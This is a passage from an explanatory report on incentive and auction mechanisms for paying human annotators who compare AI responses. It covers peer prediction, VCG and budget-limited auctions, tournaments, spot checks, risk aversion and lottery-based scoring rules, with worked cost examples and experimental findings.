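|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween candy | Peer prediction | Yes | No | They passed a quiz, but some versions may have confused them | Less honesty |
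| Boxes of balls | Peer betting | Yes | Yes | Nearly all passed an easy question | More effort, similar honesty |
| Boxes of balls | Bet on the correct box | Yes | Yes | Nearly all passed an easy question | The most effort, similar honesty |
| Covid survey | Peer betting | No | Some, to remember | Full explanation, but less clear than flat pay | More admissions of one breach, no clear change for two |
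| Forecasts | Score against superforecasters | Yes, later | Yes | General idea only | More accurate |
| Forecasts | Score against real outcomes | Yes, later | Yes | General idea only | More accurate, by a similar amount |

Peer payments did better on tasks where people had to work to find the answer, as the theory would suggest. But the experiments also differed in their rules, in how often people played and in whether players could see one another's answers. The candy game would better test the role of effort if some players had to solve a puzzle before seeing their candy.

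In both experiments that compared them, scoring people against the truth did at least as well as peer payments. This supports using gold questions or later outcomes wherever a developer has them, and keeping peer payments for comparisons that nobody can check.

### Is the evidence good enough to use?

Lehmann concludes that the evidence that these rules work is still too sparse and weak to recommend them to organisations in science, policy or business. The main reason is that the rules are complex. If people can't tell how their answers affect their pay, the incentives can't influence them as the theory predicts, and an experiment can't properly test the rule.

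Many existing experiments have other faults. Lehmann repeatedly found participants who did little better than random guessing, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a payment had led people to report what they knew. Most studies also paid a fixed bonus to the top scorers, such as the best third, instead of paying everyone according to their score. Someone who needs to finish near the top may then gain by giving a riskier answer than the one they believe.

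Lehmann argues that researchers should judge a peer payment against simply asking people, since that is the usual alternative when nobody knows the truth. Simply asking often works fairly well. A confusing payment can make answers worse, and paying for accuracy may weaken people's own desire to do a good job.

This verdict seems right for AI feedback, although annotation has some advantages over the harder problems in Lehmann's review. Many peer payments assume that each person sees one noisy clue about the same thing. Lehmann considers this assumption reasonable for labelling data, but not for complex forecasts. Annotators also do many similar tasks, so they have more chance to learn how a payment works. The experiments don't show whether they would learn to read carefully or to cheat.

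Lehmann's review describes no trial of peer payments for comparing AI responses. The safety-comparison experiment described earlier tested gold questions, and the sushi studies only calculated what people would have earned for answers they had already given. Lehmann calls similar calculations with old forecasts "a fruitless exercise", because payments are meant to change how people answer.

A basic trial would be inexpensive. Researchers could plant a factual error in one response of each pair, so that they knew which response was better. They could then randomly assign annotators to flat pay, a bonus for gold questions, a fully explained peer payment, or flat pay with a reminder to be honest. If accuracy were 75% with flat pay and 80% in another group, about 1,100 comparisons per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 50 cents per comparison, the four groups would cost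 about $2,200 before bonuses. The trial would need to be larger if some annotators were much more accurate than others.

The experiment would also have to last long enough for annotators to learn how to exploit the payment, since the share of candy games in which everyone claimed M&M's grew over 20 rounds. Researchers could test whether the payment led annotators to hide minority tastes by including pairs of answers that differed only in length. They could first ask for annotators' preferences under flat pay, then see whether those who liked long answers began choosing short ones once their pay depended on other people's choices.

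## What does honesty cost, and can a fixed budget cover it?

Making people honest often requires paying them more than their work costs them. Auctions can keep this extra pay within a fixed budget, but they make people honest only about their price. Bonuses for careful labels are expensive if the developer judges every comparison separately and can't fine anyone. Judging an annotator on a hundred comparisons at once removes most of the extra pay.

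### Paying $30 for $6 of work

Suppose a developer needs three annotators for a batch of comparisons, and four apply. The job would cost them $1, $2, $3 and $10 in time and effort, and only they know these figures. In a VCG auction, the developer asks all four for their costs, hires the three cheapest and pays each one the amount by which their taking part lowers the others' total cost. If the $1 annotator dropped out, the developer would have to hire the $10 annotator, and the others' total cost would rise from $5 to $15. The $1 annotator therefore receives $10. The same calculation gives the other two $10 each, so the developer pays $30 for work that costs the annotators $6.

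The high price removes the reason to lie, because each of the three winners gets $10 for any quote below $10. Paying people only what they ask for might not save money, since anyone who guessed the fourth annotator's cost could ask for $9.99. More competition would lower the payments. If a fifth annotator could do the job for $4, VCG would pay the three winners $4 each, or $12 in total.

### An auction that stays within its budget

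Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, shows that VCG can far exceed a fixed budget. Suppose a buyer has $1,000 and ten equally useful people apply. Nine have very low costs and the tenth would cost the full $1,000. VCG hires the nine cheap ones and pays each $1,000, or $9,000 in total, because it would still hire any one of them at almost any price within the budget.

Singer proposes a different rule for a buyer with a budget B and equally useful applicants:

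1. Rank the quotes from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest number k for which the k-th quote is no more than B/k.
3. Hire the k cheapest people, and pay each of them B/k or the next-lowest quote, whichever is smaller.

In the four-annotator example, a $12 budget is enough to hire three people at $4 each. The $3 annotator could quote anything up to $4 and still earn $4, but would lose the job by quoting more. With a $6 budget, the rule hires only two people at $3 each, although a developer who knew everyone's costs could have hired three.

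Singer proves that this rule always hires at least half as many people as a developer with that knowledge could afford. No truthful rule that stays within the budget can guarantee more. The guarantee improves in large markets, where each person's cost is a small part of the budget. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Procurement Auctions with Divisible Agents* (2022) cites a 2014 mechanism by Anari, Goel and Nikzad that achieves a fraction of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

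The guarantee no longer holds if one person is indispensable. Singer compares this to buying wine when only one seller has a corkscrew. Suppose a job is worthless without an Icelandic speaker, and only one applicant speaks Icelandic. The developer has to hire her at any quote within the budget, so a truthful rule has to pay her the entire budget, leaving nothing for anyone else.

These results also concern how much work the developer gets, not its surplus, which is the value of the work minus the payments. *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) proves that a buyer with no prior knowledge of people's costs can't guarantee itself any fixed share of the best possible surplus.

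On a real platform, workers arrive one at a time, so a buyer can't wait to compare all the quotes. Singer and Mittal, in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, designed automatic pricing for this situation on Mechanical Turk. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing Markets with Heterogeneous Tasks* describes a truthful auction for workers who are each willing to do only certain tasks. The paper reports tests in simulations and in a Wikipedia translation project with Mechanical Turk workers, and concludes that the auction is practical.

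"Truthful" in all this work refers only to people's costs, not to their labels.

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, make the same distinction for surveys on sensitive subjects. In earlier auctions for personal data, people could lie about their price but not about the data. Ghosh and colleagues assume people can lie about both, and use a form of peer prediction to keep them honest. Under some assumptions about how people value privacy, the total payment falls towards zero as the survey grows, because a larger crowd hides each person's answer better. Annotation doesn't get cheaper in this way, because reading two responses takes the same effort however many other people are working.

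### An auction for AI responses

*VickreyFeedback* applies an auction to preference data, but the sellers are language models, and they sell their answers. Four models answer the same prompt, and each declares the quality of its answer. The developer buys the two answers with the highest declared quality and pays both sellers the lower of the two declared values. The paper suggests using length as a stand-in for quality.

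The paper calls honest bidding a dominant strategy, but its formula doesn't support this. Suppose the four models declare qualities of 100, 80, 60 and 40. The top two receive 80 each, but the runner-up could raise its payment to 99 by declaring 99 instead. Measuring quality by length prevents false declarations, since the developer can count the words, but it encourages sellers to pad their answers.

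The researchers simulated the auction with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, using GPT-4's ratings as the declared qualities. The standard version of the dataset pairs the best response with a random one of the other three, while the auction version pairs it with the second best. They trained a small model on each version and had GPT-4o judge the results.

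Pairs from the auction cost more on average, because highly rated responses tend to be longer, but they were better value on a small budget. With a quarter of the data, the models trained on auction pairs did better against the original model than the one trained on standard pairs did. With all the data, ordinary training on auction pairs lost this advantage, apparently because the pairs contained too few bad responses to learn from. Giving more weight to pairs with a large gap in quality brought the win rate against the standard version to 50%.

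The experiment shows that choosing pairs carefully can stretch a small budget. It doesn't test the auction's effect on honesty, because the researchers assumed that every seller declared its quality truthfully.

### Why the payments don't balance

VCG payments rarely add up to zero. In the 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no payment rule can always make payments add up to zero while also making honesty a dominant strategy and choosing the outcome with the highest total value.

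In the earlier example of three groups sharing a model, group 1 pays $5,000. Suppose the company divides this equally among the groups to be fair, and each gets back $1,667. Group 2, which values model B at $4,000, now has a reason to claim B is worth $4,900. Model A still wins, but group 1's charge rises to $5,900 and group 2's refund rises by $300. To keep everyone honest, the company has to keep the money or give it to somebody whose reports don't affect the charge.

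A platform that connects developers with annotators could face a shortfall. Suppose a batch of labels is worth $10 to a developer and costs an annotator $6 to produce. VCG charges the developer the annotator's cost, $6, and pays the annotator the value to the developer, $10. The platform has to cover the $4 difference. It could avoid the loss by posting a fixed price of $8, which also gives neither side a reason to lie. But then a batch worth $7 to the developer would go unsold, even though it costs only $6 to produce.

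### What a careful comparison costs

Small differences in price matter at the scale of AI training. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent at least $25 million on preference data for its 2023 model Llama 2.

In the running example, careful reading costs an annotator 20 cents. If the developer checks every answer, it has to pay about 67 cents for each correct one. Careful annotators are right 80% of the time, so the average bill is 53 cents per comparison, plus the cost of the trusted answers. If the developer instead pays a bonus for matching another annotator, the bonus has to be about $1.11. Careful annotators match 68% of the time, so the average bill is 76 cents.

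The rule that subtracts agreement on different comparisons looks much cheaper, at 20 cents on average, but a careful annotator would owe the developer $1.11 on 16% of comparisons.

Few people would accept a job on those terms. Under limited liability, a developer can pay an annotator little or nothing but can't fine them. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment, which here is $1.11. This rules out fines but raises the average cost of a comparison to $1.31. Collecting 10,000 comparisons would then cost about $13,100, compared with $5,300 for checking every answer.

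With fines, the developer could also use either of the other two rules and pay only the cost of the work. For example, it could pay 33 cents for a correct answer and charge 33 cents for a wrong one. On average, a careful annotator would earn 20 cents and someone who guessed would earn nothing. Without fines, the developer has to pay annotators more than the work costs them.

*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example where the worker's profit is very large. Full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10. Easing off slightly saves the worker $1 but lowers the average score only to 9.9. To make full effort worthwhile, the buyer must therefore pay $10 per point, or $100 for $10 of work. Deducting $90 from everyone's pay would bring the average down to $10, but a worker unlucky enough to score zero would owe $90.

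The bills above also assume that the developer knows what reading costs. If reading costs some annotators 40 cents, the developer has to double the bonus to motivate them, and everyone else gets the larger bonus too. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) studies a bonus for matching when the cost of effort varies like this, and proves a limit on how much the buyer loses while learning what to pay.

### Judging a hundred comparisons at once

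Much of this expense comes from paying for lucky guesses. An annotator who guesses agrees with a careful one half the time, and a payment rule that judges each comparison separately pays for all of those agreements.

Suppose the developer instead counts an annotator's matches over 100 comparisons. It pays nothing for the first 50, the number a guesser would get on average, and $1.25 for each match after that. A careful reader gets about 68 matches and earns $22.50, which is $2.50 more than the effort is worth. A guesser also earns about $2.50 on average, because guessers sometimes get more than 50 matches. A rate just above $1.25 therefore makes careful reading more profitable than guessing, and it costs the developer about 22 cents per comparison instead of 76.

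The table shows the average cost per comparison under four payment rules, with no fines. In the right-hand column, annotators earn money only for results above what they could expect from guessing.

| Payment rule | Judging each comparison separately | Judging 100 comparisons together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all checked | 53 cents | 21 cents |
| Correct answers, one in ten checked | 53 cents | 25 cents |
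| Matches with another annotator | 76 cents | 22 cents |
| Matches on the same comparison minus matches on different ones | $1.31 | 24 cents |

The differences between the rules almost disappear because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if the developer judged only ten comparisons together, the last rule would still cost about 35 cents per comparison.

Annotators would have to wait for their money, and someone who left after 20 comparisons might get nothing for careful work. A developer could add a guaranteed wage, but it would have to pay guessers that wage too.

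### Which score responds best to effort

Zhang and Schoenebeck measure how well a score responds to effort with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = increase in average score per unit of effort / standard deviation of the score

The standard deviation measures how much a score typically varies by chance. In the running example, reading all 100 comparisons instead of guessing raises the number of matches by 18, and the standard deviation is about 4.7. Sensitivity is the gain divided by the standard deviation, which here is 3.9. Subtracting matches on different comparisons leaves the gain at 18 but raises the standard deviation to 6.8, so sensitivity falls to 2.6. If the developer checks every answer, sensitivity is 7.5.

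*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* points out that penalties like this subtraction protect honesty without making the score respond more to effort. A developer can offset the extra noise with more comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons quadruples the gain from effort but only doubles the random spread, so sensitivity doubles.

### Paying by rank

In a tournament, the developer sets aside a fixed sum, ranks annotators by their scores and pays prizes to those at the top. The scores can come from gold questions or from a peer payment rule. The developer knows the bill in advance because the total can't exceed the prize money, whatever annotators report. Annotators never owe the developer money.

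Zhang and Schoenebeck assume that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and that annotators are equally able and choose the same level of effort. Under these assumptions, a more sensitive score never increases the prize money the developer needs, and usually reduces it. In Xu and colleagues' example with two annotators and one prize, halving the sensitivity doubles the prize, unless the prize was already at the minimum needed to cover the annotators' effort.

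A single large prize is the cheapest way to motivate effort from people who care only about their average earnings, but it may not pay enough to make the job worth taking. Zhang and Schoenebeck describe ten people who would each put in $10 of effort to compete for an $80 prize. Each can expect to win only $8, so nobody should enter. Raising the prize to $100 would make them work harder than the buyer wants and raise their costs. The buyer can instead split $100 equally among several winners, choosing the number of winners so that $10 of effort remains each person's best choice.

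Zhang and Schoenebeck used simulations based on two real sets of crowd work to compare paying workers through tournaments with paying them in proportion to their scores. Each simulation had 52 workers, who did 100 tasks each. For almost every target level of effort, proportional pay without fines cost much more than the tournament, whose cost stayed close to the value of the effort.

Tournaments can also reward dishonesty. Someone who needs to finish first may gain from a false report that lowers their average score but makes it more variable, just as a losing team might take a risky shot. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that adding enough random noise to everyone's score removes this incentive in a winner-take-all tournament, if honesty gives the highest average score. But noise also lowers sensitivity, so the developer has to offer more prize money. In the simulations, tournaments with this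 noise were still much cheaper than proportional pay.

The simulated workers were all equally capable. In a real workforce, weaker annotators might see that they had no chance of a prize and stop trying. Zhang and Schoenebeck leave such differences to future work.

### What a peer payment is worth in checked answers

Sensitivity is hard to interpret by itself, so Xu and colleagues convert it into a peer payment's spot check equivalence, which is the share of answers a developer would have to check against the truth to motivate effort equally well. A value of 1 means the peer payment works as well as checking every answer, and 0 means it works no better than checking none.

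In the running example, checking n answers has a sensitivity of 0.75 × √n. The bonus for matches has a sensitivity of 3.9, about the same as checking 26 answers out of 100. The rule that subtracts matches on different comparisons is about as sensitive as checking 12.

Xu and colleagues found much higher values in their main simulations. Fifty simulated workers, with error rates taken from a real Mechanical Turk job, did 50 tasks each. Each task had five workers and four possible answers. When workers put in 60% of full effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum, which pays more for matches on rare answers, both did better than checking 60% of the tasks. The Correlated Agreement rule did slightly worse than checking half of the tasks.

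Output agreement does well partly because Xu and colleagues' simulation assumes that workers honestly report what they see. This leaves out the rule's main weakness, which is that workers may hide an unusual finding to match the majority. The figures therefore measure how well a rule motivates effort, but not how well it protects honesty. Kong's rule, based on multiplying two batches of answers, has one of the strongest honesty guarantees but performed poorly because its scores were very noisy.

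The values also depend on how hard everyone is already working. If most annotators guess, their answers are a poor standard for judging anyone else, and the peer payments are worth little. Unlike output agreement and the peer truth serum, the Correlated Agreement rule improved when each worker did more tasks, because it had more data to estimate which answers are correlated.

### When to buy more trusted answers

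Whether gold questions are the better use of money depends partly on whether the developer wants more than one opinion on each pair. A bonus for matches requires two annotators per pair at about 22 cents each, or about 45 cents per pair. If ten of every 100 comparisons are gold questions, the developer pays an annotator about $25 for all 100 and gets labels for 90 new pairs. That is about 28 cents per pair, not counting the cost of the gold answers.

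On these figures, gold questions are cheaper per pair if each use of one costs less than about $1.50. If an expert charges $10 for a trusted answer, the developer has to use it with at least seven annotators to stay below that, and annotators may learn to recognise a reused question. If the developer wants two labels per pair anyway, to measure how often people disagree, the bonus for matches is cheaper even if the gold answers are free.

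Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue more strongly for gold questions. In their model, people who make no effort can still agree perfectly, because they all notice the same superficial feature, such as how well written an essay is, without judging the essay's quality. They conclude that adding peer payments to spot checks doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, and makes things worse.

Xu and colleagues reply that this result depends on restrictive assumptions, including a fixed payment for each checked answer. A developer that checks fewer answers could pay more for each one. But they accept that easily noticed features are a serious problem for peer payments. Annotators can tell how authoritative an AI response sounds much faster than they can tell whether it is true, and rewarding them for agreeing on how authoritative it sounds could encourage models to make things up.

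In that situation, more peer labels would only add to the agreement, so the developer would do better to spend the money on a few gold questions where the more confident response is wrong.

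## What if a dollar is not worth the same to everyone?

Most proofs that payments reward honesty assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they already have or stand to lose. Real participants have limited funds, dislike uncertain pay and worry about keeping their accounts. A spending limit can make an honest VCG report unaffordable, a dislike of risk leads people to understate their confidence under a scoring rule, and a threshold bonus can make a peer payment reward lying. Theorists have fixes for all of these problems, but when researchers tested one on students, explaining it in detail made them less honest.

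### Where the VCG proof counts dollars

In the VCG proof, a participant's welfare is the value of the outcome minus the charge. This assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that each outcome has a fixed money value to the participant, however much they pay.

Risk aversion alone doesn't break the proof, because honesty leaves a participant at least as well off as lying, whatever the others report. The proof can fail when the value of an outcome depends on how much money the participant has left, which economists call an income effect. Suppose a department would pay $10,000 for a slot in which the developer customises a model for it. After spending $7,000 on one slot, it might offer only $5,000 for another. The department can't say what the second slot is worth until it knows the price of the first, but VCG can't set the prices without the department's report.

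A hard spending limit is the extreme case. Suppose the developer sells two slots by VCG. Department 1 values each slot at $10,000 but can spend at most $12,000, and two other departments want one slot each. Department 1 could report its full values or cap them at its budget, reporting $10,000 for one slot and $12,000 for both.

| What the others would pay | Department 1 reports its full values | Department 1 reports what it can pay |
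|---|---|---|
| $8,000 and $7,000 | Wins both slots and owes $15,000, which it doesn't have | Wins one slot for $7,000 and gains $3,000 |
| $4,000 and $3,000 | Wins both slots for $7,000 and gains $13,000 | Wins one slot for $3,000 and gains $7,000 |

Department 1's best report depends on the other bids, so it has no dominant strategy.

A choice between only two outcomes is simpler. In the earlier example of three groups sharing a model, suppose group 1 values model A at $6,000 but has only $4,000. It can safely report $4,000. Model B then wins, although A is worth more in total, because group 1 reported what it can pay rather than what A is worth to it.

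Participants may also care about things the charge leaves out, such as their rating or their access to future work. In an earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $200 job had an expected cost of 20 cents. To avoid that risk, an annotator would accept 5 cents less for a comparison, perhaps by giving the answer they expect a reviewer to like. A proof that includes only the 5 cents would lead to the wrong conclusion that the annotator will answer honestly.

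### Auctions for buyers with limited funds

In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) study buyers who each have a value per item and a spending limit. With these limits, money no longer measures everyone's gains on one scale, so they replace the goal of maximizing total value with Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In their auctions, this means no buyer could resell an item to another at a profit.

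They prove that when budgets are private and buyers may want several identical items, no auction without a random element can always meet four conditions:

- Honesty about values and budgets is a dominant strategy.
- Buyers never pay more than their budget or the value of what they receive.
- The seller does not hand out money overall.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.

A seller willing to hand out money could avoid the result by paying each loser the total value that everyone else receives. In the two-slot example, the seller would pay the two losing departments $20,000 each to give away slots worth a total of $20,000.

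The four conditions are compatible if everyone knows the budgets. The clinching auction, designed by the economist Lawrence Ausubel, satisfies all four. As the price gradually rises, buyers ask for fewer items. Whenever the other buyers together want fewer items than remain, a buyer secures the difference at the current price. Without budget limits, this gives the same result as VCG.

Suppose two groups with $1 million each want computing time from the same pool. Group 1 values the whole pool at $2 million and group 2 at $3 million. VCG would give everything to group 2 and charge it $2 million, twice what it has. In the clinching auction, if both budgets are 1 and the lower value v is above 1, the lower-value group receives

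1/2 − 1/(2v²)

of the pool and pays 1 − 1/v. Here v is 2, so group 1 gets 37.5% for $500,000 and group 2 gets 62.5% for its full $1 million.

The auction fails with private budgets because a buyer can overstate its budget and keep its demand high for longer. Its rival then pays more for each item it wins and has less left to compete with, so the buyer gets later items more cheaply. *A note on the impossibility of multi-unit auctions with budget-constrained bidders* (Yi, 2023) extends the impossibility to buyers who value each extra item less than the one before. The earlier *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues) proves a related result, that under standard assumptions no non-trivial truthful auction can sell every item when values and budgets are private. It also shows that a truthful auction that may leave items unsold can bring in close to the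 maximum revenue if each buyer's budget is small compared with that revenue.

*Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) proves that a randomised auction can be truthful and Pareto optimal even when budgets are private. For a good that buyers can divide into any shares, the only profitable lie in the clinching auction is to overstate one's budget. The seller can deter this by randomly charging each buyer either nothing or their whole declared budget, with odds that keep the average payment the same. Anyone who overstated their budget then risks a bill they can't pay. But the honest group 1 would face an even chance of paying $1 million or nothing instead of a certain $500,000, so this remedy works only for buyers who don't mind the gamble.

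Whether a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction exists also depends on what buyers want. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that one exists when each buyer wants only one item. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) gives one for buyers who want only certain items, if their budgets and the lists of items they want are both public. If the lists are private, no such auction exists. *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) proves that none exists when buyers have a separate value for each item, even if the auction is randomized and budgets are public.

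The positive results may help a company that trains a model for its own departments, because it probably knows their budgets. A developer selling influence to hospitals or user groups probably doesn't know what those buyers can spend. Paid annotators don't face spending limits because they receive money, but uncertain pay can still distort their reports.

### Why a cautious person says 74%

Under the quadratic scoring rule described earlier, an annotator who is 80% sure of A earns the most on average by reporting 80%. They receive 96 cents if A turns out to be more accurate and 36 cents if B does. But suppose their satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay, so they need four times the money to be twice as satisfied. They then do best by reporting about 74%, which pays 93 cents if A is more accurate and 45 cents if B is. This lowers their average pay by less than half a cent in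 exchange for a smaller loss if B is more accurate.

A reward model trained on these reports would put A ahead by about 1.05 points instead of 1.39. The error would also vary from person to person, because some people dislike risk more than others. A developer couldn't correct it without knowing how much each annotator dislikes risk.

A fixed bonus for picking the right response avoids the problem. The annotator either gets the bonus or doesn't, so anyone who wants the money should pick the response they think is more likely to be right. The same idea can work for a scoring rule if the score sets the annotator's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount they receive.

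### Payment by lottery ticket

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, turn any scoring rule of this kind into a lottery. After the annotator states a probability q and the developer learns the answer o, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The annotator wins a fixed prize if their squared error, (o − q)², is below that number. Their chance of winning is therefore

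1 − (o − q)²

The earlier payments in cents become percentage chances of winning the prize, so someone who is 80% sure and says so has an 84% chance of winning. Saying 74% slightly lowers that chance and no longer makes the payment safer, because the prize is the same either way. Honest reporting is therefore best for anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize, whatever they think about risk.

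Hossain and Okui tested the lottery on 153 students in Japan. The students were told how many balls of each of three colours were in an urn of 100. They stated the probability that a randomly drawn ball would be a certain colour, once with direct payment under the quadratic rule and once with the lottery. The researchers knew the correct probability, so they could measure each student's error. The typical error was about 13 percentage points with direct payment and 10 with the lottery. More risk-averse students shifted their answers towards 50% under direct payment but not under the lottery, as the theory predicts.

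Hossain and Okui cite earlier evidence to the contrary, a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which people paid with lottery tickets behaved as if they were less indifferent to risk than people paid with money.

The lottery also doesn't work if the annotator has a personal stake in the answer. Someone who will lose a contract if response B proves more accurate might claim to believe that it is, so that a prize would offset some of the loss. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem without complete knowledge of how the person values money.

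### Explaining the lottery made people less honest

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to the lottery as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as three in ten, and then had to state that chance. The correct answer was on the screen, and copying it gave a student the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

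The researchers told all the students that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. They varied how much else the students knew, with about 60 students in each group. One group saw the chances of winning for any answer they considered. Another got the same figures and a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third saw no figures. The table shows how often students reported something other than the number on the screen.

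| Information about the lottery | False reports | False reports when the correct answer wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Chances shown, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15% of the students who saw the figures were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those who didn't. With the figures on the screen, false reports tended towards 50%. Reporting 70% when the correct answer was 80% lowered the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raised it from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn came up. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

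Students' attitudes to risk in a separate test didn't predict who would misreport, so the cause may not be the caution that the lottery was meant to neutralise, even though the misreporting looks like it. The calculator's effect, which was only borderline significant, suggests that some students couldn't combine the two chances. Others may have wanted a decent chance of winning in either case. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked people to choose directly among the pairs of chances, most still failed to choose the best pair.

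The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Without showing participants the figures, they confirmed the original finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the gap. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures.

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the same researchers, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage honest reports. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found in robustness checks that the 2022 results generalise to other settings and tasks.

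Hiding the figures from annotators, like the assurances described earlier, would probably work less well over time. Another group in the 2022 experiment started without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their report had given them. Their rate of false reports began at 21.7%, the same as in the group without figures, and rose to 34.2% in the last two rounds.

The experiment is weaker evidence about effort, because copying a number takes none. Students also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn, and seeing the figures moved those answers towards 50% too. But a clear incentive might make annotators read more carefully and also shade their answers.

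### When a bonus rewards the rare answer

Peer payments have a similar weakness if people care about something other than their average score. Suppose annotators check responses for a type of error. Each careful reader finds it in 20% of responses, and two careful readers both find it in 12%. The peer truth serum, which gives more points for matching on a rare answer, awards 1/0.2 = 5 points when both report an error and 1/0.8 = 1.25 points when both report none. The table compares three ways of answering when the other annotator is honest.

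| | Honest | Always "error" | Always "no error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of at least 1.25 points | 84% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of 5 points | 12% | 20% | 0% |

If each point is worth a fixed amount of money, honest reporting pays best. But if the developer pays a bonus only for top scores, someone who reports an error every time without reading anything wins it 20% of the time, while an honest annotator wins it 12%.

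The danger shrinks if the developer averages many scores before comparing them with a threshold. Over 100 responses, an honest annotator has about a 97% chance of averaging more than 1.25 points, compared with roughly 10% for one who always reports an error. Bonuses based on a few tasks, or reserved for very high scores, are more likely to reward the lie.

Fear of a low score can also give annotators a reason to lie. Under the rule that subtracts agreement on different comparisons, an annotator who does two comparisons and answers "left" to both is certain to score zero. In the running example, an honest annotator has about a 5% chance of scoring −1, the worst possible result. If annotators could lose their accounts over a negative score, clicking left without reading might be the safer choice.

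### Honesty at every payment level

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a standard that rules out these cases. Let S(honest) be an annotator's score when they report honestly, and S(other) their score under any other strategy, with the other annotators honest in both cases. Honesty is stochastically dominant if

P(S(honest) ≥ t) ≥ P(S(other) ≥ t) for every t

This is equivalent to honesty being best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whether they love risk, hate it or need to reach a particular threshold. In the table above, honesty passes at 1.25 points and fails at 5.

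Output agreement passes whenever each annotator's own answer is also the one another annotator is most likely to give. Each task has only two results, a match or no match, so an annotator does best by giving the answer most likely to match, which is the honest one. This covers the running example, where the developer shuffles two responses and asks which is better. The Kendall tau payment of Chen and colleagues gives a similar guarantee for rankings. Output agreement can fail when one of the possible labels is rare, as in the earlier error-checking example.

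A developer can fix other truthful rules by turning each score into a lottery. The developer rescales the score to a chance between 0 and 100%, then awards one point with that chance and nothing otherwise. Under the peer truth serum, a match on "error" would always win the point, and a match on "no error" would win it 25% of the time. Honest annotators would then have a 30% chance of a point, compared with 20% for those who always give the same answer. Since there are only two possible results, the higher chance is better for everyone.

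Rounding makes the score noisier, which lowers its sensitivity to effort. If the developer averaged the scores from 100 tasks and then held a single lottery, they would lose almost all the benefit of averaging. For output agreement on n tasks, using a single lottery would divide sensitivity by √n. A better method is to split the tasks into K separate groups, hold a lottery for each and average the results, which is √K times as sensitive as a single lottery. In the error-checking example with 100 tasks, the peer truth serum has a sensitivity of about 3.7 without rounding, 2.2 with a lottery for each task and 0.22 with one lottery for all of them. With Correlated Agreement, the developer has fewer groups to average because each score needs two tasks.

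These repairs also rely on people choosing whatever gives them the best chance of a prize, and many of the Pittsburgh students didn't do that.

### Fixing how often each answer appears

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* also introduces enforced agreement, a rule that needs no lottery over the score. The rule fixes in advance how many times each answer will appear in an annotator's scored reports. If an annotator gives one answer too often, a computer changes randomly chosen reports to the other answer until the totals match. The annotator then earns a point for each match with another annotator. The changes affect only the score, so the developer can still train on the original reports.

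The earlier example of rare errors shows why this helps. In that example, a second reader had a 40% chance of finding an error if the first reader found one, and a 15% chance if the first did not. Suppose an annotator checks ten responses and finds errors in two. Under output agreement, an annotator who reports honestly gets 7.6 matches on average, while one who hides both errors gets 8.

Suppose the developer requires two reports of "error" and eight of "no error". An annotator who reports honestly meets those totals and still earns 7.6. If the annotator instead hides both errors, the computer changes two random reports to "error", and the annotator's average earnings fall to 6.8.

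With the totals fixed, an annotator can lie only by swapping answers between responses. Each swap moves an "error" report from a response where it had a 40% chance of matching to one where it has a 15% chance. It also moves a "no error" report from an 85% chance to a 60% chance. Both changes make a match less likely, so honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching every score. The developer doesn't need to know how common errors are, because the proof works for any totals. The proof assumes only that when one annotator finds an error, another is more likely to report one.

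The guarantee is for questions with two possible answers. With three, it holds only if another annotator is equally likely to give a particular answer whichever of the other two views the first annotator holds. That is implausible for a scale such as "worse", "about the same" and "better", where people are more likely to confuse neighbouring answers than opposite ones. With more than two answers, enforced agreement can still make honesty pay best on average, but only if the developer knows how likely each pair of answers is to occur together.

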